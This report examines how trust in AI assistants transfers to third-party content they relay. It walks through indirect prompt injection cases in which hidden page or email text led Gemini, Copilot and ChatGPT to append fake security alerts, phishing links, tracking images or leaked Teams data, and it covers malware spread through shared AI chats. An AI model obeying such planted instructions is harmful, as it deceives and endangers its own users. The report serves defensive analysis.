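# How trust in an AI assistant carries over to content it relays

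## What it means for trust to carry over to relayed content

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini use a large language model, a system trained to continue text, to answer questions in ordinary language. Conversations with early assistants involved only one user and one AI. Current assistants also read web pages, emails and files for the user, so a conversation may now contain material from many sources, including the open internet, as OpenAI explains in *Understanding prompt injections*.

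Suppose someone asks an assistant to summarise a web page about claiming a tax refund. The page gives a deadline, a list of documents and a telephone number for help, and the assistant repeats all three in its own typeface and tone. The page may also have had an odd address, clumsy spelling and a dozen adverts, any of which might have put the reader off, but the summary leaves them out. If the telephone number belongs to a scammer, the reader now sees it in the same paragraph as the assistant's own explanation of how refunds work.

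*Relayed content* is text, links or images from a third party that reach the user through an AI assistant or its official site. *Trust transfer* happens when people find relayed content more credible than they would at its source because of the assistant or site that shows it. Some transfer may be reasonable, because an assistant that picks its sources with care has done part of the reader's checking. Transfer is a concern when no one has done the checking that would justify the extra credibility.

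### Forms of relay

When an assistant quotes a passage, it reproduces the words exactly and usually names the source, so the reader can see that they belong to someone else. Quotation can still affect how credible the content seems. In *Effect of source attribution on perception of online news stories* (Sundar, 1998), 48 people read three online news stories with attributed quotes and three without, and rated the stories with quotes as significantly more credible than identical stories without them. A *provenance cue*, which is anything in an interface that shows the user where content came from, can therefore also work as a recommendation.

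A summary mixes the page's content with the model's more thoroughly, because the model rewords the page's claims and may add background from its training in the same sentence. To tell which parts came from the page, a reader has to open it and compare.

Assistants often display links and images unaltered, so the third party decides where a link leads and what an image shows. Links matter most for fraud because they take the user somewhere else. In a demonstration known as ChatGPhish, phishing text appeared inside ChatGPT's summary of a page.

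The last form involves no summarising. Several makers of assistants let users publish a conversation at a public address on the company's own site. Anyone who opens it sees the company's real domain in the address bar, although a stranger steered the conversation. Chromium's *Guidelines for URL Display*, written by the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, briefly covers cases where a domain owner supplies a third party's content from its own address space. The developers acknowledge that users may be confused about who owns the content, but consider this problem generally outside what a browser has to defend against. Yet they also write that the address bar is often the only security context users see directly. On a published chat, it correctly identifies the company but doesn't show that a stranger steered the conversation.

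### How third-party text gets into an answer

A language model processes the developer's instructions, the user's messages and anything the assistant has retrieved as one long sequence of text, called its context. *Web fetch tool*, a page in Anthropic's developer documentation for Claude, describes how web pages enter that context. The model decides to fetch a page based on the user's prompt and the available addresses. Anthropic's servers retrieve the full text and add it to the context, and the model then writes its answer. In a newer version of the tool, the model can first write code to filter the page so that only the parts it judges relevant are added.

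Developers have to switch citations on in this tool. When they do, the software around the model receives the answer in pieces, and each cited piece includes the source document's title and the exact character positions of the supporting passage. Anthropic requires developers who show the output directly to users to include citations to the original source, but developers choose how prominent to make them. A typical chat window shows the paraphrased page, the model's own remarks and any links in one column and in the same style.

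David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, points out in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025) that current models enforce no security boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt. In his example, a recruiter uses a model to score CVs, and one candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to approve it for interview. This is *indirect prompt injection*, in which someone plants text in a page, email or file that an AI system reads and treats as an instruction. The attacker needs no access to the system itself, only to something it will read.

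An injected instruction could make an assistant print a message that the attacker wrote. Developers can train models to prioritize genuine instructions, or mark retrieved text as data, and David C expects such measures to reduce the risk without ever eliminating it. But relayed fraud does not require injection. In the tax example, the assistant did what the user asked and passed on the swindler's number in a faithful summary.

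Chromium's *Security Guidelines for LLMs and other large models in Chrome* requires developers to assume that an attacker who controls any input to a model controls all of its output, and forbids using a model to clean up untrustworthy data. By that rule, a summary of a dubious page deserves no more trust than the page. Engineers can apply the rule because they know what went into the model's context, but people who read the output mostly don't. The guidelines also call for obvious signs that model output is in use and for information about the source of its inputs.

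### What a browser keeps for itself

A web browser faces the same difficulty because it displays strangers' content, and it responds by dividing the screen. A *reserved display area*, such as the browser's address bar, is a part of the screen that only the product can write to, so third parties cannot imitate the product there. Eric Lawrence (2017), in *The Line of Death*, describes a boundary just under the address bar. The browser usually controls the pixels above it, and the website controls everything below. An attacker who controls a block of pixels can make it look like anything, including a part of the browser.

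Lawrence, who has worked on browsers at Microsoft, acknowledges that the boundary is imperfect. The site chooses the icon and title on its tab, which is above the line. The domain name is accurate but can still mislead, as with an address like paypal-account.com, which has no connection with PayPal. Many phones have no dependable region at all, because apps take up the whole screen.

An assistant's answer has even less structure than a web page in a browser, because everything in it arrives as the model's text. The closest precedent in Lawrence's account is Outlook.com, which used to mark some emails as coming from a trusted sender with a notice inside the message area. Phishers copied the notice into the top of their own emails. A "verified source" badge made of text in an assistant's answer would have the same weakness wherever a page could get the model to write one. An *origin label*,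 a provenance cue attached to one passage or link that names the third party it came from, would be harder to forge if the app generated it from the citation data and displayed it where the model's text cannot appear.

People need protection from forgery, but they also need to understand what they are looking at. Chromium's *Security Considerations for Browser UI* reports that, in the project's own research, users did not understand the line of death well. An element's position on the screen mattered less than its familiarity and visual cues, such as a logo or an account name. An assistant's page looks familiar and has many such cues, regardless of who wrote the content.

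The address bar is also a *passive indicator*, a sign the user must notice unprompted. Other examples are padlocks, badges, standing disclaimers, and the company name that browsers once showed beside the address of sites with a special kind of certificate. An *active warning* is a message that interrupts the task until the user responds.

### Two reasons to expect transfer

Research on trust transfer between organisations began well before chatbots. In *Trust Transfer on the World Wide Web*, Stewart (2003) studied how people judge an unfamiliar company when a site they trust links to it. In her experiment, a link made the two organisations seem more alike and more likely to have a business relationship, and both perceptions raised trust in the linked site. This happens because people form an impression of a group quickly and interpret later information to fit it, so their judgement of one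 member spreads to the others to the extent that the members seem to belong together.

Stewart and Zhang (2002) studied hypertext links in *An Experimental Examination of the Effects of the Nature and Direction*. They asked shoppers to choose a laptop after visiting two sites, one belonging to a computing magazine that earlier tests had shown people trusted, and the other to an unknown vendor. The first site they saw had no link to the other, a link labelled as a partner's, or a link labelled as an advertiser's. In a pretest with 114 people, those who saw any link rated the interaction between the two organisations 7.59 points higher than those who saw none. Partner links scored only 1.80 points higher than advertising links. Most of the effect therefore came from having a link at all, and labelling it as an advert reduced the effect only slightly. The more interaction people perceived, the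 more they trusted the vendor, though the relationship was modest (a coefficient of 0.21). Perceived similarity made no detectable difference in this sample.

A summary plausibly suggests a closer relationship between the assistant and the page than a link does, since the assistant has read the page and repeated its claims. But Stewart's shoppers could see two separate organisations, and readers of an AI answer may not see the second one at all. In that case, the more basic issue is *source orientation*, which is whom people think they are dealing with when a machine produces the words.

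Sundar and Nass (2000), in *Source orientation in human-computer interaction*, tested whether people who behave socially towards a computer are responding to the machine itself or to an unseen programmer they have in mind. Everyone in the first study had an identical interaction, but the researchers told some participants that they were dealing with computers and others that they were dealing with the programmers. If people had been thinking of a programmer all along, the two groups should have reacted alike, but they differed significantly. A second study, which replaced the programmer with a hypothetical person elsewhere on the network, also found differences. Sundar and Nass concluded that people respond to the computer as an independent source of information.

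*Conceptualizing sources in online news* (2001), by the same pair, showed that the apparent source affects how people read words it did not write. The study gave 48 people the same six news stories and varied only who had supposedly selected them: news editors, the computer terminal, other users of the service, or the readers themselves. Perceptions of the stories varied significantly with the supposed selector. On this view, someone who reads a summary of the refund page will tend to take the assistant as its source. This makes the page's claims more credible to them only if they think better of the assistant than of the page.

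There is also evidence against transfer. *Online news portals get credibility boost from trusted sources* (Penn State, 2012) describes a study of 231 students in which Sundar and three doctoral students placed banners on news stories to show both a portal (Google News or the Drudge Report) and an original source (the New York Times or the National Enquirer). A trusted source made the portal seem more credible, but appearing on a respected portal did not make a low-credibility source seem more credible.

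The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. Stewart's vendor was unknown, whereas the American students could see the National Enquirer's name on the page and presumably had a settled opinion of it. The Penn State team also found that readers with little interest in a story judged it by the portal, the most immediately visible source. Trust should therefore transfer most when the original source is obscure or unnamed and the reader is not very involved, as when someone skims a summary of a page they have never heard of. This is an extrapolation from studies of news portals and laptop shops, and it needs to be tested on assistants directly.

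### Measuring it

Transfer can be measured as the share of people who act on a piece of content when an assistant relays it, minus the share who act on the same content at its source. In an invented example, if 60% of readers would call the refund helpline after seeing it in a summary and 45% after seeing it on the original page, transfer is 15 points. The comparison is easiest to interpret for quotations, links and hosted chats, which can leave the content unchanged. A summary also changes the wording, so a researcher has to separate the effect of better prose from the effect of the assistant's name.

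A large transfer is harmless if it applies only to sound content, so we also need to measure *discrimination*, the gap between how often people act on genuine content and how often they act on fraudulent content. In the next example, also invented, some of the relayed helplines are genuine and some belong to scammers.

| Invented example | Call a genuine number | Call a fraudulent number | Discrimination |
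|---|---|---|---|
| No cue | 60% | 60% | 0 points |
| Assistant's logo beside the number | 75% | 75% | 0 points |
| Origin label beside the number | 55% | 25% | 30 points |

A cue helps here only if it makes people better at telling genuine numbers from fraudulent ones. The logo raises calls to both by 15 points, so it would look like a success in a trial that used only genuine numbers. The origin label does improve people's choices, because it deters a few people from calling genuine numbers and many more from calling fraudulent ones.

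Even then, the trade-off depends on how common fraud is. If 1,000 readers each see one phone number and 10 of them see a fraudulent one, 6 people call a swindler without a cue, and 2 or 3 do with the origin label. But calls to genuine helplines fall from 594 to about 545, so the label prevents roughly 14 useful calls for every fraudulent one. That may be worthwhile if the fraud empties a bank account, but not if it wastes five minutes.

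Few studies measure discrimination directly, and many do not measure action at all. Some measure *stated trust* instead. The survey in *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026), for example, had respondents rate chatbots, experts, friends and family, search engines, the press and television, and social media on a four-point scale, for subjects from health to elections. These ratings describe a general attitude to chatbots, and someone who rates chatbots low may still call a phone number that a chatbot gives them because looking it up elsewhere is inconvenient. Stewart and Zhang asked about intention to buy, which is closer to action but is still a questionnaire answer.

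Other studies measure *noticing*, whether people see a cue or spot a fake. Lawrence recalls a 2007 visit from a large financial company whose information security department had passed round a screenshot of a web page. The page contained a picture of a whole browser window, including the address bar, and nobody in the department could tell that the window was fake. Lawrence could, because it was styled like an older version of Windows than the desktop around it. The department's staff were professionals examining a printout, with more time and suspicion than a person in the middle of a task would have. People who notice a cue may also not respond to it, since a reader can see an origin label clearly and not care what it names.

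The third outcome is *behaviour*, meaning what people click, open, call, install or buy. *Seeing to Think?* (2026), an experiment on how conversational AI displays its sources, recorded both how people searched for and used information and how far they trusted it, which lets researchers check whether trust and behaviour change together. People can open a source and still misjudge it, so only a comparison between sound and unsound content can show whether extra clicks helped them.

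## Phishing text inside a ChatGPT page summary

Phishing is fraud in which someone poses as a trusted company to get a password or money. Many people have learned to be suspicious of it in email. Between July 2025 and May 2026, security researchers showed that three AI assistants could deliver phishing messages inside their summaries. Each time, indirect prompt injection made the assistant add a false notice to an otherwise normal summary.

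### Email summaries in Gemini and Copilot

The first case involved Google's Gemini, which can summarise messages in Gmail. *Phishing For Gemini*, by Marco Figueroa (2025), describes an email that a researcher submitted to 0DIN, the Mozilla programme Figueroa manages, which pays people who find flaws in AI systems. The email contained an instruction in invisible text, such as white letters on a white background, so the recipient saw an ordinary message. Gemini read the underlying code, followed the instruction and ended its summary with a warning, apparently from Google, that the recipient's password was compromised and that they should call a support number. The email needed no link or attachment, so spam filters had little to detect. A journalist later got Gemini to add a link to a phishing site as well, according to Startup Daily's *Scammers can now use Google Gemini for phishing as pretend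 AI*.

Researchers had reported similar attacks on Gemini in 2024, and Google had published defences, but Figueroa found that the technique still worked. According to TechBriefly (2025), Google said it was strengthening those defences and had seen no evidence of real attackers using the method.

Andi Ahmeti, a researcher at the security company Permiso, reported a related flaw in Microsoft's Copilot in January 2026. Permiso's *CO-PILOT, DISENGAGE AUTOPHISH* compares three places where Copilot summarises emails: a button in Outlook, a chat pane beside the message, and the Teams app. When the instruction planted in an email was short and obvious, Copilot refused to summarise the email. Longer and more natural emails produced mixed results. The Outlook button sometimes gave a normal summary and sometimes included fragments of the planted text. The chat pane was usually more cautious, but it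 followed the instruction in some email programs. Teams followed the instruction most readily, repeating the attacker's text after a normal summary. Someone who had seen Copilot refuse a suspicious email in Outlook would have had little reason to expect it to behave differently in Teams.

In some tests, Copilot also looked up the recipient's recent Teams messages and put material from them into the attacker's link, so clicking the link could have sent that material to the attacker. Microsoft reproduced the behaviour within five days and traced part of the problem to how some email programs displayed content and handled links. It finished installing fixes on 11 March. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-24950 · Microsoft · M365 Copilot+28* (2026), an entry in a vulnerability database, gives the flaw a severity of 7.1 out of 10, with a high impact on confidentiality and a low impact on integrity.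 The score mostly reflects leaked information, so a summary that deceived its reader but leaked nothing would score lower, even if the reader then handed over a password.

### How ChatGPhish works

Ahmeti published the ChatGPT case, Permiso's *ChatGPhish*, on 29 May 2026. It used the Firefox browser, which can send the page on screen to ChatGPT to be summarised. The first test page was a README, the introductory document of a software project, on the code-sharing site GitHub. Ahmeti added instructions for any AI that summarised the page to finish with an account notice. ChatGPT summarised the project, then immediately added a notice that a new device had joined the user's account, with a link to a site Ahmeti had chosen. The notice had the same formatting as the summary, and no label showed that it came from the page. Phishing emails have to pass through spam filters, and their recipients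 have had some training in spotting fraud, whereas this attack only needs a visitor to ask for a summary of a web page.

In this attack, the model first follows the planted instruction, and the ChatGPT app then turns the model's text into what the user sees. Models usually write in Markdown, a notation in which a few punctuation marks turn a word into a link or make the app load a picture. The app made the links clickable and loaded the pictures even when their addresses came from the page. Permiso therefore considers this a flaw in how ChatGPT displays answers, and says Firefox is not at fault.

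A second version replaced the link with a QR code. Someone who hovers over a link on a computer can see where it leads, and a password manager may refuse to fill in a password on the wrong site. A QR code moves the user to a phone, where neither protection applies, and the address never appears in the answer. A third version needed no click, because loading the picture sent a request to a server that Permiso controlled. The server recorded the user's internet address and browser type, and the time ChatGPT produced its answer. An attacker could use this to confirm that a particular person had read a particular page through ChatGPT, and then target them.

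To rule out GitHub as the cause, Ahmeti repeated the test on an ordinary web page about Kosovo. ChatGPT again summarized the page normally, then added a planted link under a heading for additional resources. This version may be harder to spot than the account alert, because readers expect a summary to suggest further reading.

### OpenAI's response

Permiso reported the problem on 29 April through Bugcrowd, which handles vulnerability reports for OpenAI. The next day, OpenAI replied that the report lacked the detail needed to reproduce the behaviour. Permiso sent a fuller version with screenshots on 1 May. That version was first marked "Not Applicable" and later marked a duplicate of an earlier report. The duplicate status suggests that OpenAI already knew of the issue, but it doesn't show whether the company planned to change anything. Permiso says it asked on 7 May to discuss the phishing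 and tracking risks further, and it lists no reply before publication.

Two days after publication, eWeek concluded from this timeline that OpenAI did not appear to have fixed the problem (*‘ChatGPhish’ Attack Turns ChatGPT Summaries Into Phishing Lures*, 2026).

It is unclear whether ChatGPT still behaves this way. In June 2026, OpenAI introduced Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that limits the requests ChatGPT can send to outside servers (The Hacker News, *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction*, 2026). It is meant to stop injected instructions from sending out private data. But a false alert with a link can mislead the user without any data leaving the conversation until the user clicks.

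### Evidence for trust transfer

Permiso's screenshots show that ChatGPT's interface didn't distinguish the page's text from the assistant's. No users took part in the tests, so they don't show how people respond, and Permiso mentioned no victims. The Hacker News (2026) called the attack scenario hypothetical. Permiso also gave no success rate over repeated attempts, so it is hard to say how often an attacker would get a false notice into a summary.

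The claim that readers trust these notices more than the underlying page is therefore an inference. Permiso's Copilot research asserts that scepticism drops when a message appears in a summary panel, but it did not measure this. Ahmeti told Underhill (2026), in *AI Email Summaries Create a New Phishing Attack Surface*, that the most interesting finding was how much more convincing the output became inside the assistant's interface. This is the attack designer's impression. It fits Sundar and Nass's finding that people treat the computer as the source of what it displays, but their participants were not deciding whether to act on a security alert.

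The inference is still reasonable, particularly for the account notice. A ChatGPT security alert would look out of place at the bottom of a GitHub project page, and hardly anyone would act on it. If 5% of readers clicked on the same alert in a summary, nearly all of those clicks would count as transfer. But the alert also claims to come from OpenAI, which could add to its credibility. An experiment would need to separate the effect of OpenAI's name from the effect of ChatGPT's formatting, perhaps by comparing the alert with the additional-resources link, which claims no official origin.

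### Remedies that work without the user noticing

A company could try to catch the planted instruction before the model reads it. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) acknowledges that such filters usually miss well-developed attacks, because spotting one can be as hard as spotting a lie. OpenAI also tries to limit the damage when an attack succeeds. An attacker needs both a way to influence the model and an action that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, so the company can restrict the action. This is harder with ChatGPhish because the user performs the dangerous action, by opening a link and typing in a password, so the restrictions would have to cover what the answer displays. Ahmeti argues for such restrictions in TechNadu's *When Third-Party Content Appears Inside ChatGPT Responses, Trust Gets Transferred Unintentionally*, reasoning that attackers need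 only one path through a model's safeguards.

Refusing to load remote images would stop the tracking request and the QR codes in Permiso's demonstrations, even if the user suspected nothing. An attacker could still build a QR code out of text characters or, as in the Gemini case, plant a phone number. Summaries would also lose charts, maps and product photographs. The app could offer to load a picture on request, as many email programs do, but the user would then have to decide whether the picture was safe.

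**Making links from summarised pages unclickable** would also protect people who noticed nothing suspicious. The app could compare every address in the answer with those in the retrieved page and disable the matches. An attacker might get around this by having the model assemble an address from pieces, so it would be safer to disable every link the app couldn't trace to the user or another approved source. Even then, the planted text could include instructions to copy the address or call a number, though the extra effort should put some people off. Disabling links would hamper legitimate use more than disabling images would, because people often summarise a page to find useful links and need links to check the summary. Keeping one working link back to the page would preserve most of the checking, but readers would have to find the other links there themselves.

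OpenAI already restricts which links ChatGPT itself can open, based on where the links come from. After an attack called ZombieAgent, OpenAI barred ChatGPT from opening links found in emails unless they appeared in a well-known public index or the user had supplied them, according to *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack as a vicious cycle in AI*.

OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes a broader version of this check. A web crawler with no access to conversations records public addresses. ChatGPT automatically loads an address the crawler has recorded, because an address that existed before the conversation is unlikely to contain the user's private data. If the crawler hasn't recorded the address, ChatGPT looks for another site or shows the user an active warning. The check is well suited to preventing leaks, but a phishing site can be public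 too. An attacker could publish a fraudulent page or a QR code, wait for the crawler to record it, and use the same address for every victim. OpenAI states that the check does not guarantee that a page is trustworthy or that a site won't try to manipulate its visitors.

Extending the warning to all links from summarised pages would close that gap, but it would interrupt people constantly. OpenAI cautions that frequent false alarms can train users to click through without thinking. A summary can also prepare its reader to approve a warning. The Hacker News lists a flaw in BrowserOS, a browser with a built-in AI agent, in which hidden instructions in an article produced a summary that could trick users into approving an authorisation step. The developers have since fixed the flaw.

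### Remedies that the user has to notice

**Origin labels and separate blocks** would restore the distinction between the assistant's words and the page's, which ChatGPhish removed. Figueroa recommends visually separating the AI's text from quoted source material, and Ahmeti wants the app to track where content came from through to its display on screen. This is easy for a direct quotation, but in a summary the app may not be able to tell which sentences the page's author steered. The safest option is for the app to put everything the model writes after reading a page inside one frame labeled with the page's address. The app would have to draw the frame outside the model's text, or an attacker could plant text that appears to close the frame and then continues as if the assistant had written it.

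That frame would surround both the honest summary and the false alert, so readers would have reason to be equally careful with both. It would help most against the alert, because an OpenAI security notice would look out of place in a box labelled as someone else's page, while the additional-resources link would look normal there. The label could even help an attacker, because a README's address begins with GitHub's name, and a reader who trusts GitHub may not realise that a stranger wrote the document. The main drawback is clutter, and readers may soon stop noticing a label that appears on every summary. Later experiments on AI agents measured how often people notice that something is wrong, but none of the research on ChatGPhish did.

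Showing full link destinations requires little beyond screen space. In Permiso's first demonstration, the link led to a domain with no evident connection to OpenAI, so a reader who noticed this would have had good reason to stop. A more careful attacker would register an address that resembled OpenAI's, or link to a reputable site that forwards visitors elsewhere. In its tracking test, Permiso used a link-shortening service to hide an image's real location. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT generated links* leaves much of the checking to the user. It explains that third parties can insert malicious instructions, that the app will ask for approval of certain links, and that people should review where a link goes and make sure they trust the site. The advice is sensible, but someone who believes OpenAI wrote the alert may not think to follow it.

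**Showing account notices only in a reserved area**, such as an account menu outside the conversation, would mean that any account notice inside an answer is fake. A page could still get the model to write one, so users would have to know the rule and remember it when alarmed. The app could help by removing passages that look like account notices. Figueroa proposes a related filter that scans summaries for phone numbers, web addresses and urgent security language. This filter would also catch an accurate summary of a bank's real fraud warning, and it could miss a calmly worded link to further resources.

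A reserved area also has to stay closed to other content. The Hacker News reported that the security company Check Point had found a flaw that let ChatGPT's preview feature for web code open a popup window whose contents an attacker fully controlled. The attacker could deliver the code through a shared chat and use the popup to show a convincing fake ChatGPT update that installed malware. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 18 September 2026. Web pages can also imitate a browser window, so a reserved area only helps people who can tell it from a copy. The restriction would affect legitimate use very little, but OpenAI would have to follow it without exception, because a single genuine account notice in a chat would teach users that such notices can be real.

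## Malware instructions in chats shared on official AI sites

ChatGPhish had no known victims, but criminals have used another feature of AI assistants, chat sharing, to steal people's passwords. When users of ChatGPT, Claude or xAI's Grok publish a chat, the company behind the assistant hosts it on its official site.

The person who shares a chat controls much of what readers see. Malwarebytes' *Google ads funnel Mac users to poisoned AI chats* (2025) explains that attackers can publish only the polished, helpful part of a conversation and hide the steps that led to it. Because the attackers are the user, they can ask the assistant directly for the text they want and don't need indirect prompt injection.

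### A search for disk space

On 5 December 2025, the security company Huntress investigated an alert from a Mac infected with Atomic macOS Stealer, a program that steals passwords and other data. According to Huntress' *AMOS Stealer Exploits AI Trust*, the victim had searched Google for how to clear disk space on a Mac. Two results near the top led to shared chats, one on ChatGPT's real site and one on Grok's. Huntress got the same chats from several similar searches.

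The victim opened the ChatGPT chat, which had numbered steps and assurances that the clean-up would not touch personal data. One step was to paste a line of code into Terminal, a program for giving a Mac typed commands. The line contained an encoded web address, so the victim could not see where it led. The line downloaded a script that asked for the Mac's password and used it to take full control of the Mac. The malware then collected saved passwords and cryptocurrency wallet data. macOS normally checks downloaded apps before they open but does not check pasted commands this way, so the victim saw no warning.

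It is not entirely clear how the chat reached the top of the results. Huntress's report describes manipulation of Google's rankings, but co-author Jonathan Semon said the victim had clicked a sponsored result, according to IT Brew's *With shared AI chats, malware masquerades as help*. Google told IT Brew it had suspended advertising accounts linked to the campaigns, so attackers probably paid for at least some of the placement.

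### Signs that a stranger made the page

Kaspersky's *Infostealer has entered the chat* (2025) describes a similar campaign from the same month. A Google advert for Atlas, OpenAI's web browser, led to an installation guide in a shared chat on chatgpt.com. Following the guide installed the same stealer. The attackers had prompted ChatGPT to write the guide and then cleaned up the conversation.

The page had two accurate signs of where the guide came from. Its address began with chatgpt.com/share/, and a line above the chat read "This is a copy of a conversation between ChatGPT & anonymous". Kaspersky thinks a careful user would immediately recognise it as a stranger's chat, while someone less careful or less familiar with AI might accept the guide without question.

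Even a careful reader could misunderstand these cues. The address helps only people who know that "share" marks pages published by users. The line names ChatGPT as a participant but doesn't make clear that the other person could steer its answers and choose what to publish. A reader might think "anonymous" protects a customer's privacy. Kaspersky did not interview victims, so we don't know whether they missed the cues or misread them.

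Kaspersky also asked ChatGPT whether it was safe to follow the instructions, and ChatGPT answered that it was not. A user could therefore have checked the instructions quickly and easily, but people are unlikely to do so unless they already have doubts.

### Variants in 2026

*LLMShare* (Maharaj, 2026), a report for the security company Push Security, describes a later attack that used a page on chatgpt.com made to look like an outage notice. The notice claimed that ChatGPT had too many visitors and asked people to download the desktop app. The attackers built the page with a feature that displays web code written in ChatGPT, and advertised it to people searching for ChatGPT. The only signs of its origin were two buttons at the top, "Show code" and "Remix with ChatGPT".

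The download button led to a copy of OpenAI's download page on an unrelated domain. Malwarebytes' *Fake ChatGPT download site infects Windows and Mac users with malware* (2026) found that the site gave Windows and Mac users programs that steal passwords.

Other attackers used shared Claude chats that posed as installation guides from Apple. Zscaler's *ClaudeFix*, about a campaign in June 2026, shows a chat labeled "Shared by Apple Support". Zscaler thinks the attackers probably set "Apple Support" as their display name, which Claude's site then inserted into its own label. An origin label can therefore mislead readers even when the app generates it, if the app lets a stranger choose the name. According to Huntress' *How a Google Search for Claude Led to MacSync*, one victim of a similar chat in July became suspicious and shut down their computer, but they had already run the command in the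 chat.

Also in July, people who searched Bing for Claude's desktop app found a fake download page on claude.ai. It was an Artifact, a small page or app that Claude generates and users can publish. Huntress' *The AI Attack Surface* reports that the campaign hit more than 29 organisations, although every public Artifact carries the notice "Content is user-generated and unverified."

Huntress lists a fake download page for Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, as an August variant of the December attack. Osmani and Waizel (2026), in *When Trust Becomes the Payload in a Fake Codex ClickFix Campaign*, found the page on Google Sites, which lets anyone publish a web page at a Google address. The attackers used OpenAI's brand and Google's domain rather than a shared AI chat.

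### How many people were affected

No one has published a total number of victims. Most available figures are counts of clicks or visits, which include people who read the page and left.

In the December campaign that Sophos investigated, shared ChatGPT chats sent readers to a fake GitHub page containing the malicious command. Sophos researchers were able to read the attackers' click counter, and ThreatCluster's *Rise of Mac Infostealers* puts the total at over 50,000 clicks. Hackread's *Google Ads and Claude AI Abused to Spread MacSync Malware via ClickFix* cites a count of over 15,600 views for one malicious Artifact.

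Trend Micro's *Threat Actors Abuse claude.ai Shared Chat for ClickFix Malvertising Campaign* describes a campaign that began on GitLab's hosting service and later moved to shared Claude chats. Trend Micro refers to over 2,000 victims, but its detailed figures measure traffic.

Sophos' *Fake AI, real malware* gives a better idea of how common the technique is. In a year of investigations for its customers, Sophos identified 38 cases of attackers using or exploiting AI. Thirty involved fake AI software, and Sophos mentions only one with a shared ChatGPT link.

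| Campaign | Source | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared ChatGPT chats, December 2025 | Sophos, via ThreatCluster | Over 50,000 | Clicks |
| Claude Artifact, February 2026 | Hackread | Over 15,600 | Page views |
| GitLab pages, then Claude chats, April to June 2026 | Trend Micro | 2,530, of which 626 on claude.ai | Visits |
| Claude Artifact, July 2026 | Huntress | More than 29 | Organisations hit |

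### Which kind of trust mattered

The victim in December had reason to trust the instructions. Google ranked the chat near the top of its results, the domain was genuine, ChatGPT was a familiar brand, and the page looked like any other ChatGPT answer. Huntress adds that the advice was plausible and that people routinely paste commands from forums and support pages.

The case can't show how much each of these contributed, because the victim encountered them all together. Security firms also learn mostly about attacks that set off an alert, and rarely about people who read the page and closed it. Trust transfer accounts only for victims who followed the instructions because they were on an AI site, and some victims might have followed the same instructions on an unknown blog.

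Attackers paid to advertise both the fake outage notice, which did not look like an AI answer, and the Codex page, which was not on an AI company's domain. They probably expected the deception to work even with one of these features missing.

According to Trend Micro's figures, the campaign drew 1,899 visits, or about 68 a day, in the four weeks when the attackers used GitLab's service. After they moved to claude.ai in May, it drew about 33 a day in the first wave and 13 a day in the second. On this rough comparison, claude.ai did not bring in more visitors, although the attackers may have spent less on adverts in those weeks. The domain could still have made visitors more likely to run the command, but Trend Micro did not measure this.

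An experiment could settle this by giving people the same harmless instructions on different domains, with and without the AI branding and chat format, and recording who followed them. Attackers already collect this kind of data. Osmani and Waizel found that the malicious script in the Codex campaign notified the attackers' server each time someone ran the command.

### When the domain is correct

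The common advice to check a site's domain before trusting it helps against lookalike addresses, but it didn't help here because the domain was correct. Maharaj points out that even a cautious user who checked the address would see nothing suspicious. Someone with doubts about the disk-space guide might have looked at the address bar, been falsely reassured by seeing chatgpt.com, and gone ahead.

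Company pages and strangers' chats are on the same domain, so checking the domain doesn't help people tell them apart. The rest of the address may contain a clue, such as "share", but research on browsers casts doubt on how many people read addresses. Trend Micro advises users to verify addresses carefully but warns in the same sentence that claude.ai links can be malicious, so users have little to verify.

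The advice is still useful against most fake AI software. Sophos says a typical attack uses a lookalike site, and it recommends installing AI tools only from confirmed vendor domains. A second check would also have helped with the fake outage notice, because the download page was on an unrelated domain, but not with the disk-space chat, where the victim copied the command directly from the official site.

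ThaiCERT's *Hackers Abuse Google Ads and Claude.ai Chat Feature to Trick macOS Users* recommends skipping sponsored links and typing the official address. Typing the address is safer than checking it after a click, because it takes the user to the company's own front page instead of a stranger's chat. But it mainly helps people who want a particular product. Someone looking for general advice about disk space has no obvious address to type, and would have to rely on ThaiCERT's other recommendation, which is to avoid running commands they don't understand, even on trusted platforms. That advice is harder to follow now that, as Maharaj notes, many genuine AI tools ask inexperienced users to install them by pasting a command.

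### What the companies did

Google suspended the advertising accounts linked to the December campaigns, but attackers kept buying adverts. Zscaler traced all the advert links in the June campaign to Google and counted 22 campaign identifiers in one week. After Trend Micro reported the shared Claude chats, Anthropic banned the accounts responsible, disabled the chats and said it was adding more protections against abuse of the sharing feature. Anthropic also removed the July Artifact. OpenAI did not respond to IT Brew's questions about the December case, and attackers were using pages on chatgpt.com again by May.

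Removing pages limits the damage, but Huntress observes that a campaign can attract many visitors in the hours or days before the provider acts. Trend Micro recommends that Anthropic look for shared chats that contain commands or download instructions and receive visitors from paid adverts. It also wants Google to apply stricter checks to adverts that lead to shared chats. Both measures could work without the user noticing anything and would have little effect on people who share chats with colleagues or friends.

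### Would a separate domain help?

An AI company could move everything its users publish to another domain. Readers who knew the official address would then have a reason to be careful, and the standard advice would work again. The new domain would have to look clearly different, because many people would still think an address containing "chatgpt" or "claude" was official. Changing only the prefix, as Google Sites does with sites.google.com, would leave the company's main domain in the address.

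GitLab already uses a separate domain, gitlab.io, for pages its users publish. The attackers in Trend Micro's report created 92 sites there with names that imitated Claude and other products, and these sites attracted more visits than the later chats on claude.ai. Trend Micro says security filters tended to trust the domain. So a separate domain would not stop these attacks, and it would help few readers who did not already know the official domain.

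Moving shared chats to a separate user-content domain would help automated filters more than it would help readers. Google could refuse adverts that led to that domain, and an employer could block it without blocking the assistant. People who share chats would lose little, as long as the company redirected old links.

### Would a clearer notice help?

Semon suggests that AI companies tell visitors when they are reading a shared conversation and advise them not to run commands or download anything from it. The sites already had weaker notices. ChatGPT's mentioned an anonymous user, and the one on Artifacts described the content as unverified, but people still followed the instructions. The notices may have deterred others, but nobody counted the readers who saw them and left.

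A better notice would state that someone outside the company published the page and that the company has not checked it. It should not include a name the publisher chose unless the company has verified that name. It should also appear in a reserved display area that a fake outage page could not cover.

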